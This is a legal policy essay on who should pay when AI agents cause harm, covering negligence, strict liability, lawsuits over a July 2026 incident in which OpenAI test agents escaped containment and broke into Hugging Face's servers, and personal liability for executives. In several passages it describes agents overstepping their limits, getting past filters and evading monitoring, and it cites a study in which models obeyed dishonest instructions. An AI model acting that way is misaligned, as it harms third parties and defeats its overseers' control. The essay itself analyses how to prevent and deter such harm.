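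The wholesaler must also prove causation, which means showing that the attack would not have happened if the defendant had taken care, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. A developer that switched off a filter may argue that the agent would have got round it anyway. The wholesaler's own mistakes can also reduce the award. If it left a password on a public website and the jury puts 20% of the blame on it, it would typically receive $2.4 million of its $3 million. Hugging Face could face that argument if it sued, because the agents found some of its working credentials on the open internet.

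Negligence law encourages companies to take precautions that leave evidence, such as filters, approval steps and staff who read the alerts. It does less to discourage them from running a test that remains dangerous after all the usual precautions, because courts rarely ask whether a company should have engaged in the activity at all.

### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the agent more than on the conduct of the people who made it. The wholesaler could argue that the agent was defectively designed, perhaps because it could run code on other companies' servers without approval. In many states, the wholesaler would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But in California, once a claimant has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

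The wholesaler could also argue that the developer should have warned the retailer that the agent sometimes breaks into computers. The wholesaler would then need to prove that a warning would have changed what the retailer did, which would be hard if the retailer clicks through every warning. Warnings are also easy to write, so if they were enough to avoid liability, a developer might add one to its instructions and leave the agent unchanged.

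An earlier obstacle is whether software is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found few decisions on this, in which courts mostly held that software was not a product unless it was part of a physical object. That may be changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a 14-year-old's death to proceed against Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

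Claimants have an advantage when a product is on sale, because outsiders can test it. In November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI over harm to children, citing tests of a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no source of help 25% of the time, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Outsiders could not have run such a test on the research prototype behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had not sold or released it. For the same reason, Hugging Face would have struggled to treat it as a defective product.

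### Abnormally dangerous activities

Courts already apply strict liability to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts consider factors such as how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is common in the community. They think developing the most advanced AI could conceivably qualify, since few companies do it and the risks may be unusually large, but they warn that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities.

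The wholesaler would still have to trace the agent and show that it caused the loss. Suing a developer that had sold the agent might be harder, because courts rarely apply this rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. But a developer that runs the agent on its own servers has not given up control the way a seller of dynamite has, so the wholesaler could argue that the rule applies, though that argument is untested.

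The economist Steven Shavell explained in "Strict Liability versus Negligence" (1980) that, even when courts judge care perfectly, a negligence rule makes people careful while they do something dangerous, but strict liability also gives them a reason to do less of it.

The developer in the earlier example can spend $5 million on containment to cut the chance of a $200 million harm from 10% to 5%. The remaining risk costs other people $10 million on average. Suppose the test would bring the developer $12 million. Under negligence, a developer that buys the containment owes nothing for an accident, so it expects to gain $7 million and runs the test. Society loses $3 million on average. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose that $3 million itself, so it would cancel the test or look for a safer one.

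### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's proposal rests on the second of these incentives as well as the first. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he explains why he would charge developers for the risks they create through liability instead of a tax. Governments can tax some harmful activities, such as emitting carbon dioxide, because they can measure them. Nobody can yet put a price on a particular training run in that way. But Weil expects harms from AI to be easier to trace to particular systems than the effects of climate change are to particular emissions, so the law can charge developers after the harm has happened. (He would add punitive damages for near misses, which is a separate proposal.)

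He also argues that strict liability rewards research into better safeguards. Under negligence, a developer mostly has to adopt existing safety practices. If none of them makes an agent safe, the developer can follow them all and leave others to bear the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for an accident even if it had followed them all, so it has a reason to invent something better.

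Events after the July attack make this argument more persuasive. California blames the attack on a flawed test environment and a lack of proper oversight, which are ordinary negligence complaints. By September OpenAI had tightened its controls, yet an agent still got past one of its filters. If that agent had damaged somebody's server, OpenAI might have persuaded a jury that it had taken all reasonable precautions, but strict liability would have made it pay anyway.

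One objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful innovation. Suppose the test in the example would also reveal security flaws that other companies could then fix, saving them $6 million. Society would gain $3 million from the test, but the developer would still expect to lose $3 million under strict liability and would cancel it. Weil proposes subsidising the benefit directly. A $6 million grant would turn the developer's expected loss into a $3 million gain while still making it pay for accidents. But governments would have to identify the beneficial projects, and officials may find those as hard to price as the dangerous ones.

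A second concern is that other developers would learn little from strict liability judgments, because the court doesn't need to decide what the defendant should have done differently. Negligence cases examine the defendant's precautions in public, which could guide an industry that has no settled standard for containing AI agents. Weil sees the missing standard as a reason to choose strict liability, because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology they barely understand. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that most viable tort claims settle and that a final judgment can take years or even decades, so negligence may also provide less guidance than its supporters hope.

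Courts may refuse to adopt strict liability. In 1990 a federal appeals court declined to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic, flammable chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence liability was enough. A similar argument could create a problem for Hugging Face or anyone in its position. Evidence that proper containment would have stopped the agents would strengthen its negligence claim but weaken its claim that the activity is dangerous however much care people take. To avoid this problem, Weil would have legislatures write strict liability into statute rather than wait for judges, because developers need to know the rule before they decide what risks to take.

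Others would put the political effort into defining what developers must do. The legal scholar Bryan Choi argued in "Negligence Liability for AI Developers" (2024) that negligence usefully focuses on the people who build AI systems and how those people work. A statute could support this by requiring developers, for example, to run dangerous tests on equipment with no route to the internet and to prevent agents from editing their own logs. The developer would then know what the law required, and the wholesaler would only have to prove that the developer had not done it.

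This reply seems the most practical, since it would help claimants without asking courts to take a step they have resisted. It would also have covered several of the mistakes in July. But specific rules go out of date quickly, and a developer that met all of them would have little legal reason to do more. Legislators could combine the approaches by setting minimum duties for everyone and making developers strictly liable for their most dangerous tests.

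### Laws that make claims easier to prove

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the example, neither the retailer nor the developer could win simply by saying that the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise have been. The wholesaler must still prove its claim, and the defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. OpenAI, for example, could argue that it had no reason to expect the July attack. The law will probably matter most for defendants who planned to blame the software and have no stronger defense.

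The European Union has gone further with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

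Even after disclosure, an AI system may be too complicated for a claimant to explain what went wrong. If that makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes that defect or link, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. Manufacturers still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Developers of unpredictable systems are likely to use it often.

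The directive would not help the wholesaler, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes property and data used purely for business. If the agent had deleted a family's photographs, the family might have a claim. The directive also covers only products on the market, so it would not apply to a developer's internal test. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. A claimant cannot use a directive directly against a private company, so residents of a country that misses the deadline may have only the older, less helpful rules.

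The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including those brought by companies. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European wholesaler must therefore rely mainly on national negligence law, where it would often bear the full burden of proving fault.

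### Bills in the US Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the argument over whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products under federal law. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers over unreasonable design, inadequate warnings and unreasonably dangerous defects. An operator that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system could also be liable.

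The bill would mainly help the wholesaler by giving it a product liability claim that did not depend on which state it sued in. The wholesaler would still need to show what was wrong with the agent's design. The bill would do less for people harmed by internal tests, because product liability law covers what companies supply to others.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of her CLAIM Act in October 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties, such as the wholesaler, to sue them. The AI Agent Accountability Act would also create civil liability, but only for hacking.

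### Lawsuits over escaped agents

Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. The lawsuits so far may not settle the question, because Hugging Face, which has the most obvious claim, has chosen not to sue. Others have sued on different grounds.

On 29 September 2026 a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and had no proper safeguards (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). LASST is trying to enforce a California anti-hacking law through the state's unfair competition law. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Politico that he acted after Hugging Face indicated it would not sue and Nvidia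 agreed to buy the company (California Political Review, *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law*, 2026).

LASST says that, to its knowledge, no autonomous agent has hacked it. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group instead claims it was harmed because it diverted resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives the claim some support. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

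LASST must also show intent, since the anti-hacking law covers intentional access. Private claimants under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act face the same difficulty. In August 2026 an appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with such a claim against Perplexity over its shopping agents. The Indian Express notes that those agents acted for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on agents that escape.

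Even if LASST wins, OpenAI will not have to pay it damages, because private claimants can generally get only court orders and the return of money or property under the unfair competition law. LASST wants an order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers and changes how the company develops AI. Such an order could be expensive to obey, but it would not make OpenAI pay for the harm in July.

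California also does not have to prove a private victim's loss in its own lawsuit, filed on 16 November. In part of the suit, the state alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. To win on that point, California needs to show only that the promises were misleading, not that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. A drawback is that other developers may respond by promising less.

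The state also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Strict liability raises a similar question about whether anyone should run such tests at all.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two named OpenAI entities. If each of 80 escapes counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, and these demands are more likely to affect its behaviour. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press'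 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the state's claims.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most civil cases against AI companies concern what chatbots said to users. The best known is the lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. According to MLex's *OpenAI*, the parents allege negligence and strict product liability for defective design and failure to warn.

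OpenAI denied the allegations. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company said that if anything could be called the cause of Adam's death, his own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT had contributed. A manufacturer can still be liable for misuse it should have foreseen, so a court may have to decide whether OpenAI should have expected a teenager in distress to use ChatGPT this way.

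Families in these cases often have better evidence than the victim of an escaped agent. The Raines had their son's conversations, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own servers. But the families usually have more trouble proving causation, because a person made a decision between the chatbot's words and the death. OpenAI can argue that the person would have acted the same way without ChatGPT, an argument it could not make about an agent that entered a server by itself.

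Other claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to violence against third parties. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University has sued OpenAI over the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. British Columbia has sued over a school shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

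State governments are now bringing larger claims. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. The eight used the same lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Many of the allegations resemble those in the states' earlier case against Meta over teenagers and social media, which ended in a settlement in August.

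Oregon's lawsuit claims at least $2.035 billion in losses from negligence and public nuisance, a figure based on how many children in the state use ChatGPT or have access to it. Freedom Bunker reports that the state also wants penalties for each wilful breach of its trade practices law. Oregon would have to persuade a court that access to a chatbot is a reasonable measure of injury. If courts accept that measure, one lawsuit could cost a developer more than hundreds of individual claims.

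The Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, helped bring the first lawsuits against Character.AI, including the one in which the Florida judge treated its app as a product. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. The families avoided a long trial, but no appeal court will review the judge's decision, and the next claimant will have to argue again that a chatbot is a product.

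## Personal responsibility: operators, engineers and executives

When a company pays damages or a fine, its shareholders bear the loss, and the people who took the risk may lose very little. In the earlier example, a developer that always pays for its accidents gains $5 million on average from better containment. A manager who owns 0.1% of the shares gains $5,000 of that. If the containment delays a launch and costs her a $100,000 bonus, she has a strong personal reason to skip it.

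Career incentives can have the same effect even without a bonus. A manager who launches early gets the credit at once and may have changed jobs by the time anything goes wrong. A manager who delays a launch to prevent an accident usually can't prove that the accident would have happened.

Shareholders could link pay to safety or dismiss careless managers, but an employer can punish its staff only to a limited extent. In "Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment Given the Existence of Corporate Liability?" (1993), Polinsky and Shavell argued that an employee may cause harm far greater than what he would lose by being fired. The state may then need to punish him too, even if the company already pays for all the harm.

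Lawsuits against individuals often cost them nothing. US companies commonly indemnify officers who acted in good faith, paying their legal costs and often any settlement. They also buy directors' and officers' insurance. "Outside Director Liability" (2006), by Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner, reported only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets. Outside directors are part-time board members, so executives may be more exposed.

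People can't insure themselves against prison, which may be one reason politicians who are angry with AI companies talk about jail. But in the best-known road deaths involving automated driving, prosecutors have charged the person at the wheel and nobody more senior.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was alone in the car. Uber, much like OpenAI in July 2026, had built the system and was running the test, but it had given Vasquez the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency.

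Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber, which settled with Herzberg's family.

The evidence against Vasquez was strong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that her phone had streamed a television show for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, which would probably have been enough to avoid or soften the crash.

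The same investigation found many mistakes by Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it ignored her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but it was programmed to delay hard braking for a second in case of a false alarm. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

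About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers could check on drivers through a camera inside the car, but they seldom did unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

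The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the collision and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, was harsher on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*, 2019).

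When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its newer software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge Vasquez until September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, so her punishment can't have caused any of these improvements. Publicity, the investigation and Arizona's suspension of Uber's tests are more likely explanations.

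### The moral crumple zone

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Most of the blame falls on the operator, who had only limited control over what happened, rather than on the technology or its makers. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

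In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin argues that laws that put a human "in the loop" often require people to do something they do badly. People's attention fades when a machine nearly always works, and they trust machines too much even after seeing them fail. In a 2016 experiment, a robot that had malfunctioned earlier guided participants during a simulated fire. Every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route.

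Htin considers Vasquez's streaming an example of this fading attention. That seems too generous to her, because the show was already playing when the trip began, before she could have grown bored, and she could easily have put the phone away. But Uber's records do support part of the argument, because the company caught 18 drivers on their phones with very few checks and should have expected others to be doing the same.

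Vasquez therefore only partly fits Elish's description. She had real control over what happened in the last few seconds, but none over the software, the disabled automatic braking or the decision to put only one operator in the car.

People who supervise AI agents may have much less control than she did. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents work so fast and do so much that detailed human supervision is often impossible. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he described companies using AI systems to monitor other AI systems instead. The agents in the July attack exchanged some 70,000 messages. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take one person more than eight days without sleep. Prosecuting that person for missing an important message would be a clear case of a moral crumple zone.

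### Sharing fault between a driver and Tesla

Civil courts can divide blame among several parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

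In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. The jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was still appealing in November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

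The victims' side argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that they were watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) replies that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief adds that braking for more kinds of hazard could make cars stop for imaginary ones and be hit from behind. It also warns that manufacturers will abandon new safety technology if offering one feature makes them liable for leaving out others.

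The Chamber is right that a manufacturer can't prevent every reckless act, and the jury largely agreed, putting most of the fault on McGee. But the victims also say he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If so, punishing McGee would do little about other drivers with the same mistaken belief, whereas Tesla could correct it for all of them.

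Dividing damages by fault can also leave the company with too little reason to prevent harm. Suppose a camera system would cost a carmaker $10 million and prevent $20 million of harm from drivers whose mistakes the law can't deter. If the carmaker pays only 33% of that harm, the cameras save it $6.6 million, less than they cost, so it doesn't install them, and the drivers can't install them either. Punitive damages can give the carmaker enough reason to do so, although nothing in the reports suggests that the Florida jury chose $200 million for this purpose.

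### When blaming the operator improves safety

The threat of punishment can make operators more careful only if they are able to take more care. Suppose a company has one employee approve 600 of an agent's actions every hour, or one every six seconds. If she faces prosecution for approving a computer break-in, she may reject more actions, ask for higher pay or resign, but she can't read any faster. If the company faces the penalty instead, it can hire more reviewers, slow the agent down, or ask for approval only when the agent tries to log in to somebody else's server.

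A modest but likely penalty, such as a warning or dismissal, would probably deter an employee from giving an agent the payroll password against company rules. She knows the rule, and breaking it saves her a few minutes at most. She is also the person best placed to prevent the mistake. An employer can hardly supervise an agent it doesn't know about, and Dickinson Wright points out that employees sometimes deploy agents without the IT or legal department's knowledge.

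Contracts can also move the cost without making anyone safer. According to Dickinson Wright, one major AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The provider then has less reason to prevent those mistakes, because somebody else pays for them. A small retailer can't test how often a model breaks into servers, so it can't easily choose a provider with safer agents. Such terms don't bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them, so a wholesaler whose servers the agent damaged could still sue the provider.

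### Experiments on delegating to machines

Some operators deserve more suspicion, because a vague instruction to an AI agent lets them profit from misconduct without asking for it. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour" (*Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

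| How people reported the rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote exact rules for a machine, such as what to report after rolling a three | About 75% |
| They chose the examples from which a machine learned what to report | About 50% |
| They set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit | 12% to 16% |

People cheated more when they could get the machine to lie without telling it to. The pattern was similar whether using the machine was required or optional.

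In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or an AI model. They did not consistently ask for more cheating from the models than from the humans. But the models were far more likely than the humans to follow a fully dishonest instruction, which many of the humans refused. Adding a prohibition specific to the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

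The stakes in these experiments were small, and anyone who set the scale to profit could guess that the machine would lie. But a shopkeeper who tells an agent to raise her profits may have no crime in mind, and there is no evidence that OpenAI's researchers wanted their agents to cheat. Still, the results suggest that a law that punishes only explicit instructions would leave people free to cheat by giving the machine a goal instead, which is the method that tempts them most.

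"Hiding Behind Machines" (2022), by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, also suggests that decision-makers avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. In the laboratory experiment, some participants could delegate a potentially harmful task to a person and others to a machine, and the researchers compared how much they were punished when harm resulted. Small laboratory penalties are weak evidence of what a jury would do, and the Florida jury was not lenient with Tesla. But if jurors also punish people less for delegating to machines, a user who delegates to an AI agent faces a lower expected sanction than one who hires a person for the same job.

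This is compatible with Elish's worry that operators get too much blame, because the two concern different people. Feier and his colleagues studied people who had chosen to hand over a decision, while Elish wrote about people whose employers had assigned them to monitor a machine. The law could easily be too lenient with the first group and too harsh on the second.

### Executives who should have known

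The responsible corporate officer doctrine in American law allows senior people to be punished for harm they did not personally cause. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged other firms' drugs and shipped some that were adulterated or had misleading labels. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The court reasoned that customers can't protect themselves from bad drugs, so the law may place the burden of protecting them on people who can.

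The defendant in *United States v. Park* (1975) was John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses, wrote to him about it, and later found rodents in another. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted. The court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and should have known from the earlier warning that he could not simply rely on his staff. Slabe notes that an officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

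Park's total fine was $250. The same rule allows prison sentences, but they tend to be short. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg pleaded guilty as responsible officers, and a judge sentenced each to three months in prison.

Park's reasoning would fit the July attack quite well. OpenAI had several warnings in the preceding weeks, and any executive who could have postponed the test was not powerless. But courts apply the doctrine to certain public welfare laws, such as the food and drug law, and the federal hacking statute requires intent. Congress would have to write a similar rule for AI.

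Senator Chris Murphy says in MeriTalk's report that his bill with Josh Hawley would force the heads of big AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time". The bill probably does not do so clearly, because the operators and developers it covers, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), are usually companies. Prosecutors would still need a basis for charging the chief executive, such as evidence that he personally approved a test without reasonable safeguards. If Congress wants to imprison executives, it should specify which executives are liable and for which failures.

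Other places have tried harsher penalties. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, under which company officers face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. Florida has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant in its civil lawsuit, Dickinson Wright reports. A civil judgment could not send him to prison, and indemnity or insurance might cover part of the cost.

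### Named managers in British banks

Britain responded to the 2008 financial crisis by requiring banks to say in advance who was responsible for what. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the most senior appointments. If a bank breaks the rules, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, but only if they prove the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

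A case at the bank TSB shows how this could work for technology. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a company in the same group, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had relied too much on that company's assurances that it was ready. He had to check the supplier's claims properly, not guarantee that the system would work. A similar duty would have made sense at Meta, which blamed its model's escape on an outside testing firm's misconfiguration.

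British financial rules forbid companies to pay fines imposed on their staff or to insure them against the cost, so a fined manager has to pay personally. Any similar rules for AI would need the same ban.

The regime's harshest penalty is for a separate offence, under which senior managers can be imprisoned for up to seven years if their reckless decisions cause a bank to fail. The offence produced no convictions in its first eight years. Few large banks failed in that time, so the threat may have deterred reckless decisions, but the offence may also be too hard to prove.

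### Bankers in nineteenth-century New England

Nineteenth-century American banks provide better evidence that personal liability changes decisions. When a national bank failed in the 1870s, its shareholders could lose the value of their shares and owe creditors up to the same amount again. Managers usually owned shares, so they could lose their homes and savings. A banker's creditors could also claim much of the property his wife had brought to the marriage, unless the couple had married after their state passed a law protecting married women's property.

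Suppose two bankers managed the same kind of bank in the same state, and each had $10,000 and married a woman with $10,000. The one who married before the law changed could lose the couple's full $20,000 if his bank failed, while the one who married afterwards could lose only his own $10,000. The second banker therefore had less reason to fear a failure.

Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran used this difference in "For Richer, for Poorer" (2021), a study of New England banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and keep renewing loans that borrowers could not repay. In the depression that began in 1873, they lost more capital and deposits. The effect was strongest for bankers with relatively wealthy wives, who had the most to protect. That makes it harder to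 argue that bankers who married later were simply more reckless.

The researchers also found no evidence that capital investment was higher in counties where bankers had less to lose, which bears on the fear that liability stifles useful activity.

This is strong evidence that managers take fewer risks when their own money is at stake, but it does not show that the threat of prison would work on AI executives. A New England banker knew he would have to pay if his bank failed, even if nobody proved he had done wrong. An executive who expects only a small chance of conviction, after years of argument about which safeguards were reasonable, may worry much less. The closest equivalent to the bankers' liability would be to hold back part of executives' pay for several years and cancel it automatically if one of the company's agents breaks into somebody else's system. This would need no trial,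 although a rich founder might hardly notice the loss.

Evidence on ordinary crime suggests that a penalty that executives expect to face would deter them more than a single dramatic punishment would. One serious prosecution might still change the AI industry's behaviour almost overnight, as an opinion article in Common Dreams argues.

### Objections to punishing individuals

Personal liability may produce scapegoats. A company could give an inexperienced engineer the title of "responsible person" while someone else controls the schedule and budget. The British system reduces this danger by requiring approval for senior appointments and assigning responsibilities before anything goes wrong. An AI version should also reject anyone who can't stop a test. That would have excluded somebody in Vasquez's position, who could brake the car but could not expect to get a second crew member by asking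 for one.

Fear of personal punishment may also make people hide their mistakes. The risk is greater than with company fines because the person who writes the incident report may be the one who goes to prison. In the 1990s, the management scholar Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found more recorded errors in units with better leadership. She attributed this to nurses there feeling safer reporting them. A law could protect people who promptly report an honest mistake and reserve severe penalties for those who conceal one.

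Another worry is that cautious people will leave. Those who understand the dangers best may refuse to sign for a test, and bolder colleagues may take their jobs. This could well happen if the law punishes people for every bad outcome. It is less likely if the law protects people who take specific steps, and some cautious engineers might welcome such a law. An engineer who could be prosecuted for signing a false safety check has a good reason to refuse when her manager presses her to sign it. In a 2020 review by a British regulator, about 95% of the financial firms surveyed said that the managers' regime had improved individual behaviour, but the figure is probably too high because the firms were answering their own regulator.

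Engineers also object that they can't foresee what a model will do. Many are right, and it would be unfair to punish a researcher because a model she trained two years ago found a new way to cheat. But an engineer doesn't need to predict a specific attack to know that a dangerous test should have no route to the internet. The sensible approach is to hold people responsible for the precautions they control and leave the remaining risk with the company.

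### Duties that a person could carry out

A fair duty needs to be something one person can complete and a court can check afterwards. Several of the failures in July and in Tempe suggest duties of this kind.

| Duty | Who could hold it | What would show that it was done |
|---|---|---|
| Have somebody independent try to get out of the test environment before a dangerous test | The engineer in charge of the environment | A dated report of what they tried and what they found |
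| Explain why a safeguard must be off and what will replace it | The executive who approves the test | A written decision from before the test |
| Review earlier escapes before approving another test | The executive responsible for safety | A list of the causes and the repairs |
| Respond to alerts and stop the test if an agent leaves its limits | A named person on duty, with the power to stop it | A timed record of alerts and responses |
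| Give an agent only the access its task needs | The manager who puts it to work | A list of its permissions |

Carrying out these duties would not always prevent an accident. An engineer could have checked the July test environment properly and still missed the unknown flaw that let the agents out, and she should not be punished for that. The monitoring failure is harder to excuse. OpenAI's first internal alert came eleven days after the main part of the attack began. If a named person had been responsible for watching the test, investigators could have asked what that person saw during those eleven days. If that person saw nothing, they could have asked which executive had approved a test that nobody could watch.

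No one could honestly promise that a model will never try to escape, or that a human will read everything a thousand agents write. If a law required such promises, only people who did not understand them or did not expect to be caught would sign.

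## Why deterrence needs mistakes that can be survived

Damages, fines and prison sentences all come after the harm. They give people a reason to be careful beforehand only if those people expect that someone will still be there to impose the penalty and that they will still have something to lose. Both conditions are easily met after a break-in at Hugging Face or a death on a road in Tempe, but not after a disaster that bankrupts the company responsible, brings down the courts or kills everyone.

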